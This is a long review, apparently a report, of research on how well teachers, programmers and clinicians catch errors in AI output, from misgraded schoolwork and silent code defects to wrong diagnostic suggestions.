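Unlike online raters and students, teachers marking schoolwork have special knowledge of the questions and a reason to care. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. A list beside the pupil's work showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

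When the mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the low one, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, larger under the AI label. When the mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

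The AI label therefore weakened the check in only one direction, to the disadvantage of pupils who had done well. But teachers also left much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it. The 5 was 3 points from the fair mark, and the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average. Some teachers may have had reasons for this, such as wanting to encourage a weak pupil. The fair mark also assumes that all five answers deserve equal credit.

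Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they thought it was competent. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own mark, and on average rated AI graders less able than human ones. The larger effects among younger teachers and those confident with technology are also uncertain, because the estimates for some of the groups overlap.

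Checking published research takes much more work than the teachers' task, where everything they needed was on one page. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce results from leading social science journals and looked for errors in the original computer code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight.

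Teams without AI reproduced 94 per cent of the results, assisted teams 91 per cent, and AI-led teams 37 per cent. The AI-led teams also took longer. But the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than the assisted ones. As with Shi and colleagues' raters, overall scores were similar despite a loss in error detection. The errors here were other researchers', however, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people correct ChatGPT's own errors.

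The 37 per cent figure is a poor guide to current systems. An early version of the paper appeared in January 2025, and Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a lower bound on what AI can do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) evaluates two newer agents, Claude Code and Codex, which run and debug the code themselves, and concludes that they can reproduce findings. The comparison between unaided and assisted people may hold for longer, though a better assistant could change that too.

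### Does the pair beat the better partner?

A single experiment might exaggerate or understate the problem. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The pair beat the better partner by 0.46 when people were the better judges, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

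In two tasks from one of the experiments, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. By the formula above, they spoiled four more of the AI's answers in every 100 than they corrected. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they corrected 17 more than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm it, because they show only the difference between corrections and spoiled answers, not the number of each.

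The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction and the researchers making only small checks. It finds a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons because most studies didn't measure the AI alone. Without that measurement, a study can show that AI helps people, but it can't show whether they improve on what the AI would do without them.

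Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In most experiments from the earlier review, the AI gave a complete answer and a person then decided whether to accept it. The newer analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the better results, because the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways.

Results in health care are similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies. AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

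### When is a less accurate reviewer still worth having?

If the AI is better on average, the simplest policy is to remove the human reviewer. The averages above support this for some tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. But relying on them assumes that every error matters equally, that the reviewer looks at every case, and that the reviewer knows nothing the AI doesn't.

Errors rarely cost the same. Taking costs into account, a check is worthwhile if:

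errors corrected × harm avoided per error > right answers spoiled × harm caused per error + cost of the reviewer's time

Unaided people corrected 127 of Sonnet's errors and got 155 of its right answers wrong. Leaving aside the time they take, following them would reduce total harm if the average error they corrected did more than 1.22 times as much harm as the average error they introduced. For people who had seen Sonnet's three candidate answers, the threshold is about 1.5 (107 ÷ 71). Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where a few rare errors can be extremely harmful. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent such errors.

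It also helps to use people for the tasks they do well. On one group of household-robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and accepted only two that Sonnet correctly refused. They also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet correctly accepted. A homeowner would probably put up with 15 needless refusals to block 48 unsafe instructions. Averaging the results over all eight question sets hides this advantage.

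People may also know things that the AI doesn't. A loan officer who has spoken to an applicant, for example, might know about a settled debt that isn't in the file. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists improved when they received contextual information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew on much of the same evidence.

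An organisation could let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a method for designing such policies and tests it on fact-checking. It found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, so asking them to review those cases may achieve little. But if nobody reviews them, nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes, such as the 39 unsafe household tasks on which Sonnet never wavered. The AI's confidence is therefore a reasonable guide only where an organisation has checked that confident answers are seldom wrong, or that those mistakes do little harm.

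Another reason to keep reviewers is that people affected by a decision may have a right to human intervention, as some loan applicants do under the GDPR. That right does little for them if the reviewer seldom corrects anything, so measuring the reviewer's effect matters here too. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns the deployment of AI agents in companies, recommends measuring the success rate of human review, or at least stating it as an assumption.

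To measure what a human check adds, an organisation needs a sample of cases whose correct answers were established independently of both the AI and the reviewer. For each case, it should record what the AI proposed, what the reviewer decided, and ideally what a second person decided without seeing the proposal. Comparing the two people's results would show whether the reviewer lacks the knowledge to correct the AI or misses corrections because they saw its answer first. It would not show whether a different procedure could preserve those corrections.

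Measuring what a reviewer adds becomes harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. If a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 10, the observed correction rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. The organisation can collect more cases or plant errors, as researchers have done to see what programmers miss in code written by an assistant. But planted errors make mistakes more frequent, which may lead reviewers to check more carefully than they normally would.

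## Do programmers notice errors in code an assistant wrote?

Programmers can check an assistant's work in a way that a loan officer can't, because they can run the code. If the program crashes or prints the wrong total, they know something is wrong. Silent defects, errors in AI output that pass the visible checks and give no warning, are harder to catch. Whether programmers catch them depends partly on how much code the assistant writes or changes at a time. In 2021 an assistant typically finished a line of code, and today an agent can edit a whole project.

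### Finishing the line

GitHub's Copilot, released in 2021, showed its suggestions in grey at the cursor. They often completed the line and sometimes added a dozen more. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 people, most of them academics, use it on tasks in four programming languages. Participants used the suggestions to go faster when they knew what they wanted to write, and to explore possible solutions when they didn't.

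Programmers who were working faster compared each suggestion with the code they already had in mind. They looked for the function names and control structures they expected, such as a loop, and accepted or rejected short suggestions almost at once. They disliked long ones, and one participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Comparing code this way suits a single familiar line, but it favours structure over detail, so a wrong variable inside an expected loop would be easy to miss.

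People who were exploring read more closely and checked the documentation, but they had trouble repairing code they hadn't written. One participant accepted a suggestion that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant never found the cause and spent a long time adding code for an unrelated operation. Another said of such errors, "I'd rather just get it wrong myself", because the mistake would at least be understandable.

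Checking also took up much of the programmers' time. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers complete a task with Copilot and then label a recording of their session. On average, they spent 22.4 per cent of the session verifying suggestions and 14 per cent writing new functionality.

Programmers using Copilot sometimes accepted a suggestion first and planned to check it later. They went on to edit 53 per cent of these suggestions, compared with 18 per cent of those they had checked before accepting. They waited partly because Copilot might suggest a line that relied on a function it hadn't suggested yet, so they couldn't judge the line until the function appeared. By accepting several lines and judging them together, programmers themselves increased the amount of code they reviewed at once. The editing rate shows that they often returned to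 this code, but it doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

### Asking for a function

A programmer using a chat assistant describes a task, receives a whole function and copies it into the program. The programmer may not have had their own version in mind to compare it with, so they read it as a finished answer and then run it. A successful run shows that the function works for the inputs they tried, but the inputs that matter for security are often ones nobody thought to test.

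Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested this with 47 participants, two-thirds of them undergraduates. All could search the web, and 33 could also ask an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model. One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. A function that pastes the name straight into the database command will pass any test that uses ordinary names, but someone could enter a "name" containing a command that reads or deletes records.

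On four of the five tasks, participants with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than those without it. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who gave the assistant fuller instructions, or asked it for small helper functions, tended to get more secure code. Feeding the assistant's earlier output back to it could repeat or magnify a security problem.

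These results are a poor guide to the security of code from current models. The group without the assistant had only 14 people, and other work from the period found a smaller effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing in C produced only 10 per cent more security bugs with AI. Perry and colleagues also had mixed results on their one task in C. The mismatch between confidence and correctness, however, appears again in experiments from 2026.

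### Handing over the task

An agent edits the files, often runs the tests, and then gives the programmer a summary and perhaps a list of passed tests. Reading every change would use up much of the time the agent saved, so people tend to try out the result and skip the code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and moving on without reading what it wrote. Another didn't look at much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

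The same researchers, including Pattie Maes, who argued for delegation in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman, then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and had a visible failure in two. The visible failures showed up in the pre-merge checks, the tests that code must pass before it joins the main project. The code had to pass these checks before participants could move on, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

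A silent defect can be as small as one character. In one task, the agent had to write a function that merges overlapping class times in the same room. Classes from 9:00 to 10:30 and from 10:00 to 11:00 overlap and should become one slot, but classes from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 10:00 to 11:00 only touch and should stay separate. The agent's code used `<=` where it needed `<`, so it merged two classes even if the next one started exactly when the current one ended, and it turned the touching classes into a single slot from 9:00 to 11:00.

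The code gives the right answer for the overlapping pair and for two classes an hour apart. Participants could find the mistake only by testing a pair in which one class ends exactly when the other starts, or by spotting it in the code. One of the 12 people who received this defect fixed it, yet the group's average confidence that their solution met all the requirements was 4.08 out of 5.

Nine out of 12 programmers fixed a different defect, in a billing task where the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A $40 charge followed by a $40 refund left a balance of $40. Most people know how a refund should change a bill, but fewer think to test two back-to-back classes.

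### Where the checking broke down

Across all the tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). The recording of one further case was unusable. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each attempt.

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked in some way beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
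| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came outside this route, at least one of them from simply reading the code.

Most participants checked the code in some way. The most common reason they missed the defect was that their checks couldn't have exposed it, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five cases, participants had the wrong output in front of them but didn't realize what it meant. One participant said of the tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, so they tested that requirement and found the defect.

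Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of missed defects. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79 per cent). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual rating. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. A manager would therefore learn little by asking programmers whether they are sure the code works, and perhaps more by asking whether they checked this change more or less carefully than usual.

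Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. Participants also spent 62 per cent of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, against 43 per cent when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. If so, an employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily miss the reading and thinking, which are the most useful part of it.

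### What made people look harder

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They went beyond the required tests about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they more often recognised the defect when they had evidence of it. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The improvement also fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people conversing with unreliable models noticed a bad adviser only after learning the right answers.

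A visible failure had a weaker effect. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the round. Timing seemed to matter, though, as they fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) when the visible failure was in the task just before, and 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The gap remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but the 9 per cent comes from only six people. If the finding is right, a programmer whose agent is usually correct would be less watchful for most of the day.

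Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience delegating to AI agents had no detectable link to success in catching these errors.

The tasks were short and the stakes low, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. A developer who knows a project well might catch more errors. But four of the six tasks contained a defect, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious, and one suspected "a trap" after failing a task in the first round. People may check less when nearly all the code works. The 39 per cent also leaves out any correct code that participants made worse.

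### Getting more done and understanding less of it

People find errors more easily when they know how the program works. *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people know code they have just produced with AI. The 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did two tasks, with up to 75 minutes per task, and could use any AI tool for one of them. An AI model then wrote questions about each participant's code, such as where the program checks that a number is within range. Participants answered with the code in front of them, and the researchers marked the answers.

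The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without. The median share of correct answers was 87.5 per cent with AI and 100 per cent without. After adjusting for the task, the amount of code and other differences, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points.

Understanding fell much more than average on the task where AI helped most, which asked master's students to write tests for an existing program. With AI, their median completeness was 100, compared with 42.5 without it, but they answered an average of only 55 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 93 per cent without it. Only about a dozen students did this task, so the exact figures are uncertain. The drop is still a concern because other programmers rely on tests to check whether code works.

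Martin-Lopez and colleagues call the ability to answer these questions "code ownership", which is different from feeling that you wrote the code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) measured that feeling. Participants who used ChatGPT regarded 44.6 per cent of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 80.8 per cent for those who could use Google but not AI. Only 2 of 29 in the ChatGPT group claimed to be the sole author, compared with 13 of 26 in the other group. Programmers who get AI help therefore seem to recognise that the code is less their own, though they often miss its errors.

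### What developers report from their jobs

Most workplace evidence comes from developers' own accounts of their work, which can show how the job is changing but not how many errors get through. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of professional engineers who used AI assistants, one in October 2024 and the other six months later. Ninety-five engineers answered both. Engineers reported spending less time on most development tasks, and 82 per cent said they spent less time writing code. Their attention moved from creating code to verifying it. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. The engineers consistently felt more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their concentration and the mental effort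 it took.

*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers at the bank BNY Mellon, with 2,989 responses. It found that 86 per cent were satisfied with Copilot, though about 60 per cent said it saved them less than an hour a week. In interviews about what a company should measure, eleven developers and managers raised three concerns besides speed: how easily colleagues can review the code, whether developers keep their technical expertise and whether they feel ownership of the work. A company that tracks only finished tasks would miss a decline in any of these three.

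When programmers understand less of the code they submit, the job of checking it tends to fall to someone else. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with open-source software projects. Mentors used to treat a contribution that ran and passed its tests as a sign that the newcomer understood it, but they no longer could. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then discovered that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated reply.

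Mentors responded by interviewing applicants and by reviewing code without assuming that the contributor had examined it. The extra work was tiring, and one organisation left the programme because it couldn't keep up. Some projects tried to ban AI-written code, but mentors found it almost impossible to tell which code was AI-written. Rules that required contributors to explain their code were easier to apply, and mentors could also use the explanations in their teaching. The study recruited no newcomers, so it doesn't include their perspective.

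### When tests and review can replace reading

Programmers don't have to read every line. They have always depended on code they never read, such as the libraries their programs call, and some automatic checks are more reliable than a tired reader. Barke and colleagues observed one person working in the language Rust who never ran the program, because the editor marked errors in how the pieces fitted together as they appeared. Such a tool works equally well on code from a person or an AI, but it can't detect that two connected classes should be kept separate.

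The results of *Looks Fine to Me* favor good tests over careful reading. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they produced evidence that could reveal it, and in two of the other 36. Better programmers probably write better tests, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a programmer with ten spare minutes would do well to consider which input is most likely to break the code.

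Several researchers have proposed that the AI write short statements of what a program must do, and that people review those instead of the code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can do this. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. The 86 participants, all Python programmers, judged correct assertions accurately 74 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 49 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They were equally confident in both cases.

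One example is a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The AI's assertion skips all pairs with equal values, when it should only have skipped comparing a list entry with itself. If a list contains 2.0 twice, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion can wrongly report an error. A reader can easily miss this problem even though the assertion is a single line.

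Adding a plain-English explanation brought no overall benefit. People were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations than with none. This is a reason for caution about the plans agents write before they start. A sensible plan shows what the agent intends, so the programmer can catch a misunderstanding early, but it is not evidence that the finished code follows the plan. No experiment described here tested how often people treat a plan as proof that the code follows it.

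Tests can replace reading the code when a person can say in advance what the right results are, including for unusual inputs, and when the tests come from the requirements rather than the agent's code. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, it can put the same misunderstanding into each, and the tests will still pass. Testing works well when a new version replaces an old program, because a team can run both on thousands of real inputs and compare the results. It is also reasonable to skip reading a small script if someone will look over its output anyway, since a mistake there does little harm and is easy to undo.

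Tests offer less protection against inputs nobody thought to try, as with the database function that accepts a command disguised as a name. To catch that kind of flaw, a team needs security tests or a reviewer who knows the attack. A second reviewer helps only by looking for problems the first check didn't cover. If the author relies on the reviewer, and the reviewer approves the code because it passed the tests, neither of them has evaluated it.

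## Do clinicians overrule wrong advice?

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis may have to wait for a test result, or for the patient to get worse, whereas a programmer who doubts an assistant's code can run it again with different inputs. But clinicians have years of training, legal responsibility for the outcome, and usually some evidence of their own. If expertise protects people from bad advice, it should do so in medicine.

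Hospitals used clinical decision support, software that advises on individual patients, long before language models existed. Its output can range from a one-line warning to a complete letter. Clinicians dismiss some kinds of warnings almost every time, but they often accept wrong suggestions of other kinds.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may interrupt with a warning that the patient is allergic to it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 of these alerts issued at a large teaching hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them.

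Many of the overrides were probably right. Only 9.7 per cent of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had already received the prescribed drug, often after staff had recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital might be able to switch off between 52 and 70 per cent of the alerts safely.

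A high override rate is no better evidence of judgement than the loan officer's high rate of agreement. Better evidence would be prescribers responding differently when the relevant facts differed, but here they hardly did. They overrode 98.9 per cent of alerts when the patient had received the drug before, 98.8 per cent when the hospital had no record of this, and 98.5 per cent even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

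The software asks for a reason with each override, but doctors told the researchers informally that they often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. This fits alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many unnecessary warnings. Some overrides may instead be justified, because some recorded "allergies" are ordinary side effects such as nausea, and patients may have taken the drug safely elsewhere.

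Prescribers were more selective with another kind of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63 per cent of the alerts overall, 40 per cent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, about 96 per cent when the patient hadn't. They also accepted more alerts for patients who break the drugs down most slowly. Prescribers were evidently taking the patient into account, whether or not earlier use was a good reason to ignore the warning.

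A hospital can also make its alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system had flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai.

| Type of alert | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions not issued |
|---|---|---|
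| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or give a reason | 54% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 97% |

The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the level may not explain the whole difference. The 97 per cent figure is also weak evidence of doctors' judgement, because at that level the rule makes the decision and a doctor can't easily overrule it when it's wrong. Whoever writes the rules has much of the control. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the dosage rule for children using one nasal spray, and flags for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May.

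### Risk scores

A risk score can change a doctor's decision even though it doesn't recommend an action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents, doctors training as specialists, 15 invented reports of breast scans. Each report came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. The researchers prepared a right and a wrong estimate for every case and randomly assigned which one each resident saw.

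Residents early in their training recommended the right next step in 77 per cent of cases when the estimate was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. When the case was a cancer and the estimate was too low, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 91 and 89 per cent. They rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5, while early-stage residents rated theirs at 3.

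Their knowledge seems to have protected the advanced residents from wrong advice, but there were only ten in each group. They also read written descriptions of scans, which are easier to compare with a number than the scans themselves. Half the estimates were wrong, so anyone who knew enough to notice the first few errors had good reason to ignore the remaining estimates.

Even an expert can't judge a risk score's overall quality by seeing patients one at a time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

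A doctor on the ward could correctly dismiss each false alarm and still not know how many cases the model was missing. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the doctor lacked epistemic access. Checking each alert more carefully would not have revealed the missed cases, because those patients triggered no alerts.

### A suggested category for a scan

Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to rate how suspicious a breast scan looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

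Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion they received was correct. When it was wrong, the share fell to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, 25 per cent among the moderately experienced and 46 per cent among the very experienced.

These figures don't show how often radiologists would correct AI in a working clinic. The researchers invented the AI and chose its mistakes, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The system was wrong 30 per cent of the time, far more often than those in clinical use, and people may check differently when errors are rare. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers also didn't compare these ratings with readings made without AI. The radiologists may have rated some of the 12 mammograms wrongly anyway.

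A smaller experiment that Sánchez describes did include that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks on the images. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers looked at these cases less when the AI had missed the cancer. They made errors of omission, apparently because a missing mark made an area seem safe. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain here too.

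Clinicians did better in an older study of a machine already in everyday use. When an automatic electrocardiogram reading wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, they accepted it in about a quarter of cases, according to *Black Box Warning*. In 10 per cent, patients received unnecessary drugs. Clinicians seem to have rejected the rest of the wrong readings, perhaps because they are used to checking heart tracings.

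People follow bad advice from colleagues too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. The Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment were somewhat more likely to let a harsh mark stand if they thought an AI had given it, so the believed source of advice may matter only in some settings.

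### Lists of diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

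Doctors who received sound advice on every case scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half their cases scored 73.3 per cent. The first group ranked the right diagnosis top in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second in 76.1 per cent. These averages probably understate the harm from wrong advice, because they include the second group's cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, the second group ranked the right diagnosis top in only about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors.

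That would still be much better than the radiologists' result in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The doctors could use other resources and didn't have to open the AI's advice. The trial can't show whether their training helped, because all of them had received it. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors who saw cues about the advice's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

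Some of the agreement with wrong advice would have happened anyway, because doctors and AI systems can make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant listened and suggested possible diagnoses and questions to ask, but the doctor could see its suggestions in only some of the consultations.

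When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent). Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40 per cent). The doctors who saw the wrong suggestions might therefore have made more than half of their matching diagnoses without the assistant. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment can't establish that showing wrong suggestions did harm, though a large effect remains possible.

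If we count all the other consultations in the same data as having a correct suggestion, doctors agreed with the correct suggestion 82 per cent of the time when they could see it and 64 per cent when they couldn't. Seeing the assistant's suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 17 points whether it was wrong or right. Shi and colleagues' online raters also became more likely to agree with the AI in both cases.

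Doctors still did better overall with the assistant, because it was right more often than it was wrong. After adjustment, they included the correct diagnosis among their final three in 74.6 per cent of assisted consultations and 62.3 per cent of unassisted ones. Most of the gain came in harder cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower with the assistant, though the researchers treat this breakdown by difficulty as exploratory. The comparison favoured the assistant because the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, and the company that makes the assistant is among the researchers' listed affiliations.

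Doctors can also go wrong by disregarding good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which some of 50 physicians had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggest that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or wrote poor prompts, but the trial didn't test either explanation. Any proposal for doctors to overrule AI more often has to account for the possibility that they already overrule it when it is right.

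### Drafted replies to patients

Many health systems now offer doctors AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. A doctor can improve a draft's tone without checking its advice.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four with significant errors. One draft treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and only 5 of the 20 doctors flagged the mistake. For each faulty draft, at least 65 per cent of the doctors missed the error and 35 to 45 per cent sent the draft unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four.

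Those percentages mean that at least 13 doctors missed each error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so for every error at least four doctors must have changed the draft and left the mistake in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those replies as checked. The doctors were satisfied, and 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance.

Doctors seem to be choosier about AI drafts in actual use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the pilots with real patients, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. In the simulation, they had to deal with every draft, and mistakes couldn't harm a patient. But low use doesn't measure how many errors remain in the drafts that doctors send.

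Checking a draft also uses up the time it is supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of this problem based on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. If careful doctors save little time and careless ones save a lot, a clinic that rewards speed discourages checking, just as a bank does when it pays loan officers per file.

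### Does a larger contribution do more harm?

The experiments with wrong advice allow a rough comparison across different sizes of contribution.

| What the system supplied | Who judged it | Right when the system was wrong | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Early-stage residents | 45% | 77% with a right estimate |
| Risk estimate | Advanced residents | 89% | 91% with a right estimate |
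| Scan with a cancer left unmarked | Screening readers | 39% | 71% without AI |
| Suggested category | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 80% with a right suggestion |
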